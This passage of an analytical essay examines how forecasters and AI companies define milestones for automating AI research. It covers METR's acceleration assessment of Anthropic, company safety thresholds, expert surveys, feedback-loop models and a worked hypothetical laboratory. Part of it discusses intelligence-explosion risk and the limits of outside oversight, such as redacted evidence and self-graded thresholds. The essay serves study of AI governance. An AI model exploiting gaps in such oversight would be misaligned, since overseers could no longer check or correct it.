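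Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz, who quotes her, was not surprised by the result or by her reading. Her view is reasonable if the policy concerns the pace itself, but less clearly right if the policy requires AI to have caused the whole doubling.

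Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised in a statement on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the statement in full.

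### Who decides that a company has arrived

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complains that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the result and published the grade. Companies largely do the same with their safety thresholds, but with the opposite incentive. Reaching a goal on time is good publicity, while crossing a threshold means expensive security, a difficult argument about safety or a halt. A company therefore has reason to be generous in judging whether it has met a goal, and to demand strong evidence before concluding that it has crossed a threshold.

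The events of 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI announced its intern in the month it had promised, with evidence that was mostly about use, and Anthropic gave the public the lower reading of an estimate very close to 2. This doesn't prove that either company acted in bad faith. OpenAI published the figures that cast doubt on its own claim, and Anthropic invited METR in and let METR publish its criticism.

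But outsiders could check only as much as the company allowed. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That would be dangerous, because faster competitors would bring the risks closer. But the same concern makes the evidence harder to publish as AI research speeds up. Anthropic had also planned a check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusions.

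In September, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic repeated its plan to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Evaluators with that much access could catch a wrong measurement, but they would still be measuring against a threshold that Anthropic wrote and can revise, as it did in February.

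## Why forecasters moved from AGI to the automation of AI research

Leading AI companies now have thresholds for automated AI research, but earlier surveys of AI experts were mainly about AGI or something close to it. The best record of what experts expected comes from AI Impacts, a research group that ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the third survey, which was completed by 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

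They asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" meant that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, some of them part of AI research:

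| Milestone | Year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2028 or earlier |
| Replicate a good machine learning paper | About 2035 |
| Wire a new house | About 2040 |
| Research and write a good machine learning paper | About 2042 |
| Every task | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2116 |

These AI researchers expected machines to wire houses slightly before they could write good machine learning papers, and to do everything else only about five years after that. Before the question on all occupations, the survey asked about four jobs: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. Respondents also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. "Computer and mathematical" work, a category that includes AI research, was the most common answer, with 91 responses, ahead of the natural and social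 sciences with 77. Few of these respondents seem to have thought that AI research would be automated early, though people may overrate the difficulty of their own work.

They also estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion, but only one that followed human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up enormously within two years of machines mastering every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Those figures had not changed since 2016. Forecasters who now watch AI research expect the opposite order, with AI taking over AI research first and reaching human level at everything else as a result.

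### No agreed definition of AGI

The AI Futures Project says in a footnote to its December 2025 model that "we basically abandon the term" AGI in favour of more precise milestones such as the automated coder. It still uses "AGI" in headings and as a loose label for the whole group of milestones.

Forecasters moved away from AGI because surveys gave inconsistent dates for it. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. People who gave a year for a fixed probability expected machines to master every task in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a fixed year expected it in 34. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, other writers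 have reported the date for tasks far more often than the much later date for occupations.

An older questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined "high-level machine intelligence" as an easier milestone, machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly attaches this definition to the AI Impacts dates.

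Forecasts of AGI still differ widely. In July 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus put "weakly general AI" at August 2028 and the "first general AI system" at October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, used a demanding definition, under which AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected such AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

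This is a good reason to define milestones carefully, but not to choose AI research in particular, because AGI can also be defined fairly exactly, as Davidson did in 2023. The new milestones also have problems. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree on the definition of an automated coder, but their estimates of the time horizon it requires differ by a factor of 125.

### Whether AI research comes before other work

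Aschenbrenner argued that AI research would be automated early because it is done on computers and AI developers know the job well. Davidson assumed that automating AI research tasks would take somewhat less training compute than automating tasks in the rest of the economy.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the opposite order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The other eight required handling samples, operating equipment, coordinating with other people or keeping a long project on course. They argued that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already be able to do most ordinary jobs.

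This is convincing for medicine but much less so for AI research, which doesn't involve preparing tissue samples. But AI research also requires managing long projects and working with colleagues. An AI with those skills could probably do many office jobs too, so a fully automated AI researcher might arrive at about the same time as AGI. Greenblatt's broad view of the superhuman AI researcher also suggests this.

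Some sceptics go further and argue that an AI able to pick the best research ideas would already be AGI, because current systems lack this judgment. Recent evidence suggests that AI can acquire at least some of it before it reaches AGI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic ran this test itself, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing the whole project.

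If the two milestones coincide, the choice between them hardly affects the forecast date. It still affects which developments people track in the meantime, because AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic in 2026. By contrast, in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. So far, AI has changed AI research before most other work, but it hasn't fully automated either.

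### Where the economic value comes from

Erdil and Barnett's main argument is that AI will add more to the economy by doing ordinary work than by doing research. They estimate that public and private research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity after 1988. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that AI will disrupt the labour market visibly before it transforms science.

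Erdil and Barnett may well be right about value, but a forecaster can agree with them and still watch AI research. An AI company could earn nearly all its revenue from customer service and accounting while using a small part of its computing power for the research that determines how good its next model is. Erdil and Barnett also point out that firms capture little of the value of their research, which weakens the incentive to automate it. This applies less to an AI company, whose research improves the product it sells. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

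Their objection to a software intelligence explosion matters more for the choice of milestone. Epoch AI had found such an explosion about as likely as not if researchers' labour were the only input. But if research also needs experiments, adding labour helps less and less. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If labour and experiment compute substituted for each other no better than that, and initially mattered equally, even unlimited labour would raise research effort only about fivefold. Nobody knows whether AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect, as Whitfill and Wu's incompatible estimates show.

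### Later dates depend on AI's help

AI's contribution to AI research can bring every later milestone forward, so a change in its estimated size can shift a forecast by years. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the superhuman coder about five years later than the comparable version of its April model did. The largest part of that delay, about two years, came from a change in how the project modelled automation, which lowered its estimate of how much AI helps with research before the superhuman coder arrives. New parameter estimates, slower growth in chips and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about a year.

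A forecaster therefore has to estimate AI's effect on research even when predicting another milestone, such as AGI. Davidson did this, including the feedback from AI speeding up AI research while still forecasting AGI, so the feedback alone doesn't require a change of milestone. The stronger claim is that progress changes qualitatively once AI does the research, which depends on whether the feedback can sustain itself.

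### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Full automation doesn't guarantee it. The condition in their model is

r · e · c > 1

Here r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. They set r at 1 because they assume both have been tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and c, about 6.5, is the number of points gained for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The unknown is e, the proportional increase in research effort that results from one more point.

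With these values, e has to be about 15%. A one-point gain then raises research effort by 15%, which eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient and so adds roughly one more point (0.15 × 6.5).

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By the time Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, the company's models had gained 16 points. That works out to a 9% productivity gain per point, so each point leads to only about 0.6 of another.

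Feedback that strong would still die out without outside inputs. But if those inputs kept growing at a steady rate and the other numbers held, progress would eventually be about 2.4 times as fast as without AI's help (1 / (1 − 0.585)). The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could therefore come from a process that can't sustain itself.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions. One estimate in the paper is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three times. That would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9% a point. But the fourfold gain is a staff estimate that is probably too high, and labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as an estimate of salaries' share of model training costs suggests, the gain is only about 3% a point, well below either threshold.

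The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. A model that doubled research effort would meet the 15% threshold if it scored no more than 4.5 points above its predecessor. Their calculation is a reason to doubt that acceleration was already self-sustaining in 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

They also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. AI might therefore keep getting better at optimizing code and solving mathematical problems while improving slowly at work where success is hard to check. This supports treating automated AI research as a separate milestone, but it weakens the expectation that AGI will follow soon after.

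Even the narrow acceleration could be temporary. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency, and further progress would depend on the other.

The feedback does not have to become self-sustaining at a milestone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it with a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. The feedback is self-sustaining when this number exceeds 1, which can happen at any level of ability and before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while the number stays below 1. If this is right, forecasters should track the strength of the feedback as well as when particular systems arrive.

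### What outsiders can measure

Evidence of AGI would be spread across thousands of occupations, but frontier AI research happens at a few companies, which can check how much of it AI does.

Outsiders may find automated AI research harder to check than AGI. They can test a released model on accounting or law, but they can't see how an unreleased one is changing its developer's research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase can't be used to work it out because the company gave no starting point. Outsiders also have figures for total staff but not for researchers, and little information on training compute since 2024.

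Companies could supply much of this without revealing how their models work. The ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of labour and compute, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would bear directly on the dispute about scarce experiments, though managers might be as poor at estimating this as employees are at estimating their own productivity. Until companies publish such figures, the milestone is measurable mainly by the companies themselves.

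### Safeguards before the acceleration

If AI research speeds up sharply once AI does it, people will have less time to notice a problem and correct it. The companies' safety thresholds reflect this concern, and many researchers share it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI.

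The best reason for the change is that automating AI research could speed up progress, even if the acceleration isn't self-sustaining. A temporary speedup could still compress several years of progress into one, and a company that waited for AGI before preparing would be late. But full automation of research may also be too late a deadline, since the acceleration can start well before it. Some dangers, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, don't depend on automated AI research.

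### How far the change has gone

The change has gone furthest among people who work at AI companies or study them closely. The AI Futures Project, METR, Redwood Research and Forethought all treat the automation of AI research as a central milestone. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Erdil and Barnett's essay, says the view they oppose is the standard narrative. Epoch AI, which published that essay, has since developed its own scale for how much AI research is done by AI.

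Some economists have joined them, including Cunningham's co-authors from six universities, but academics in AI are less convinced. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into an autonomous AI developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

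General forecasting projects have added questions about AI research without dropping AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted part of its expert survey to AI research and still asked about AGI in spring 2026. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Even the AI Futures Project still forecasts top-expert-dominating AI, which is close to what many people mean by AGI.

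## One laboratory judged by every definition

A hypothetical laboratory trains language models and has 1,000 technical staff. Coding takes 40% of their time. AI does 95% of that coding 30 times faster than they did, and people do the other 5%. The remaining 60% of their time goes into choosing experiments and interpreting results. People still choose every experiment, because they are better at it than the AI. These numbers are invented for the example. The AI always stays within the share of compute a definition allows, so that compute use never decides a verdict.

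A project that used to take 100 hours of work included 40 hours of coding. The AI does 38 hours' worth of that coding in 1.27 hours. People spend 2 hours on the rest of the coding and 60 on everything else, so the total is 63.3 hours. Research labour therefore goes 1.58 times faster, as if the laboratory had 1,580 people. Coding alone goes about 12 times faster.

Progress speeds up less than labour, because research also needs compute. If output rises with labour to the power 0.3, software progress is about 15% faster (1.58^0.3 = 1.147). The exponent comes from METR's simple model, which avoids setting an end point for automation. The model's ranges, which are educated guesses, allow exponents from about 0.1 to 0.35, so 0.3 is near the top. With an exponent of 0.1, progress is only 5% faster. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that a 50% gain in productivity might speed up algorithmic progress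 by 15%. That implies an exponent of 0.34, which would make this laboratory's software progress 17% faster.

The gain would be larger if the laboratory reorganized its experiments around fast coding, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect.

### Who is improving the AI

The laboratory does not have a seed AI in the 1999 sense, because its AI only writes code that trains a successor and cannot rewrite itself.

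Judged by lines of code, the AI seems to have passed the crossover, the point after which a system mostly drives its own improvement. If its code is as long as a person's would be, it writes 95% of the lines. In a July note on inferring researchers' productivity from Anthropic's code, METR (2026) suggested that AI might use more than twice as much code as a person to do the same thing. At exactly twice the length, the AI's share of the lines would rise to 97% without it doing any more of the work. METR added that code nobody would have written before AI might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code.

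The answer changes if one asks what the laboratory would lose without the AI. Progress would be 13% slower, so 12 months of research would take just under 14. If the people left instead, nobody would choose the experiments and research would stop. By this test, the crossover is still some way off. The test is better because Bostrom's definition concerns what drives improvement. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research similarly guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

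### Work outside the laboratory

These facts are not enough to tell whether the AI is transformative, meaning that it will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Three other milestones can't be judged either, because they depend on jobs outside the laboratory: Davidson's 20% of all cognitive tasks, the drop-in remote worker and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Davidson expected that when AI could do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it would do 40% of AI research tasks, and this AI does 38% of the laboratory's work. But that relationship was a guess, so the 38% doesn't establish whether the AI has reached his 20% milestone.

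The AI could qualify as TED-AI even though it is worse than people at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Project requires TED-AI to automate only 95% of American remote jobs, and AI researchers hold far fewer than 5% of those jobs.

Because humans choose the experiments, the laboratory has not reached the milestones that require AI to do all of the research. These are Karnofsky's PASTA, Davidson's automation of all cognitive tasks, Aschenbrenner's automated AI researcher, Amodei's powerful AI, and both versions of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and the April 2025 version of artificial superintelligence (ASI) are even further away.

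### The coding milestones

The AI is not a superhuman coder (SC), which must do every kind of coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. People still do some of the coding at this laboratory, and its factor of 30 is relative to the staff in general.

The automated coder (AC) is harder to judge. To qualify, the AI has to match, without people, what the coding staff could do without AI. In the 100-hour project, the staff needed 40 hours for the coding. The AI finishes its own part in 1.27 hours, which leaves it 38.7 hours to do the last 5%, a part that takes people 2 hours. It would therefore qualify even if it were 19 times slower than people at that part, but not if it couldn't do it at all. The laboratory's figures don't show whether people do the last 5% because the AI can't or just because they are quicker.

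The lay-off test, whether the company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, depends on the same missing fact. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecast suggested comparing spending on AI with the payroll instead. That would be easy to check, but a company might spend heavily on an AI that still couldn't finish a project alone. The AI Futures Project forecasts that coding will be about 20 times faster by the time an AC arrives, so a laboratory where it is 12 times faster probably doesn't have one yet, though the definition doesn't include that figure.

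Greenblatt's "3x AI", which is as useful as having everyone work three times as fast, is out of reach because even infinitely fast coding would make labour only 1.67 times faster.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The laboratory would miss it even if compute were no constraint and progress rose in proportion to labour, because progress would then be only 1.58 times as fast. It also falls far short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time.

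OpenAI's High threshold is much lower, and the laboratory probably meets it. The threshold requires AI to help every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would as an assistant. An assistant who took over all the coding and worked alongside the researcher would multiply the researcher's output by at most 1.67, before counting the time spent explaining and checking. The AI multiplies it by 1.58, which is about as good. The AI also qualifies as OpenAI's research intern, since some of the coding it does would surely take a skilled person a few days.

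Google DeepMind's two thresholds aren't detailed enough to tell whether the laboratory has met them. One requires progress to be "substantially accelerating", and people could disagree about whether a 15% acceleration is substantial. The other requires AI that can replace "any" team working on AI, which could mean at least one team or every team. The laboratory's AI may be able to replace a team that only writes code, but not one that plans experiments.

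### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that AI does all the coding, still 30 times faster than the staff did. Labour goes 1.63 times faster, and progress is 16% faster instead of 15%. The laboratory now meets the definition of the AC, because the AI can do the staff's coding without them, but the other verdicts don't change.

Next, suppose the AI also matches the best researcher's taste and makes the laboratory's choices, taking as long over them as people did. This step may be smaller than it looks. In the AI Futures Project's December model, with Kokotajlo's settings, AI has the taste of a median company researcher by the time coding is about ten times faster.

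Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll, the gap in taste between median and best researchers was a factor of 3.25. They assumed that a real staff, which already includes some excellent people, would gain only the square root of that factor, or 1.8. Progress would then be 2.1 times as fast as without AI (1.158 × 1.8). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had raised his own estimate of the gap from 3.7 to 4, which would make progress 2.3 times as fast.

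The December SAR and automated AI researcher milestones are now met. So is the crossover, even by the stricter test, because the laboratory would lose just over half its speed without the AI. The staff would have to work almost 12 times as fast to make as much progress through speed alone, so the AI is also well past Greenblatt's 3x level. Whether Anthropic's doubling is met can no longer be decided. Software progress has doubled, but if growth in computing power supplies half of all progress and hasn't sped up, overall progress is only about 1.5 times as fast.

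The final case is the original laboratory with half its experiment compute. With a labour exponent of 0.3, METR's ranges imply a compute exponent between about 0.56 and 0.7. Halving the compute then slows progress by 32% to 38%, and even with the AI's help the laboratory is 22% to 29% slower than it was before it had AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a tenth of the compute leaves 40% of the pace. This implies a milder slowdown, but the laboratory is still 13% slower than before it had AI. Only the verdict on Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold changes, because progress has slowed.

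| Definition | Original laboratory | AI does all the coding | AI also has the best taste | Original with half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI (1999) | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Crossover, by lines of code | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Crossover, by what would be lost | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Transformative AI | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
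| PASTA | Not met | Not met | Undecidable | Not met |
| 20% of cognitive tasks | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| All cognitive tasks | Not met | Not met | Undecidable | Not met |
| Drop-in remote worker | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Automated AI researcher | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Powerful AI | Not met | Not met | Undecidable | Not met |
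| 3x AI | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| SC | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| AC | Undecidable | Met | Met | Undecidable |
| SAR (April 2025) | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| SAR (December 2025) | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| SIAR, and ASI (April 2025) | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| TED-AI | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Anthropic: doubled pace | Not met | Not met | Undecidable | Not met |
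| OpenAI: High | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| OpenAI: Critical | Not met | Not met | Undecidable | Not met |
| OpenAI: research intern | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Not met |
| Google DeepMind: any team | Undecidable | Undecidable | Met | Undecidable |

### Where the verdicts conflict

An AI that does all the coding is an AC but not an SC. People describe both as AI that automates coding, which leaves out whom the AI has to beat. If the best engineer codes three times as fast as the average one, an AI that is 30 times as fast as the average engineer is only 10 times as fast as the best.

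The two versions of the SAR differ in much the same way. The AI with the best researcher's taste meets the December version, which specifies how good its choices must be but not how quickly it must make them. It doesn't meet the April version, which requires it to do the whole job 30 times faster than the best researcher could, because it takes as long to choose an experiment as people did.

How that AI is classified also depends on whether the laboratory lets it make decisions. If people kept making them, the AI would still be an SAR by the December definition, which concerns only what it can do. But it would again be unclear whether the crossover had been reached, because Bostrom's definition refers to the system's own actions.

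With half the compute, the laboratory meets OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's threshold for acceleration, because the two use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold concerns how much the AI helps, and the laboratory still progresses 15% faster than it would with the same chips and no AI. Google DeepMind's threshold compares progress with historical rates, and the laboratory's progress used to be faster.
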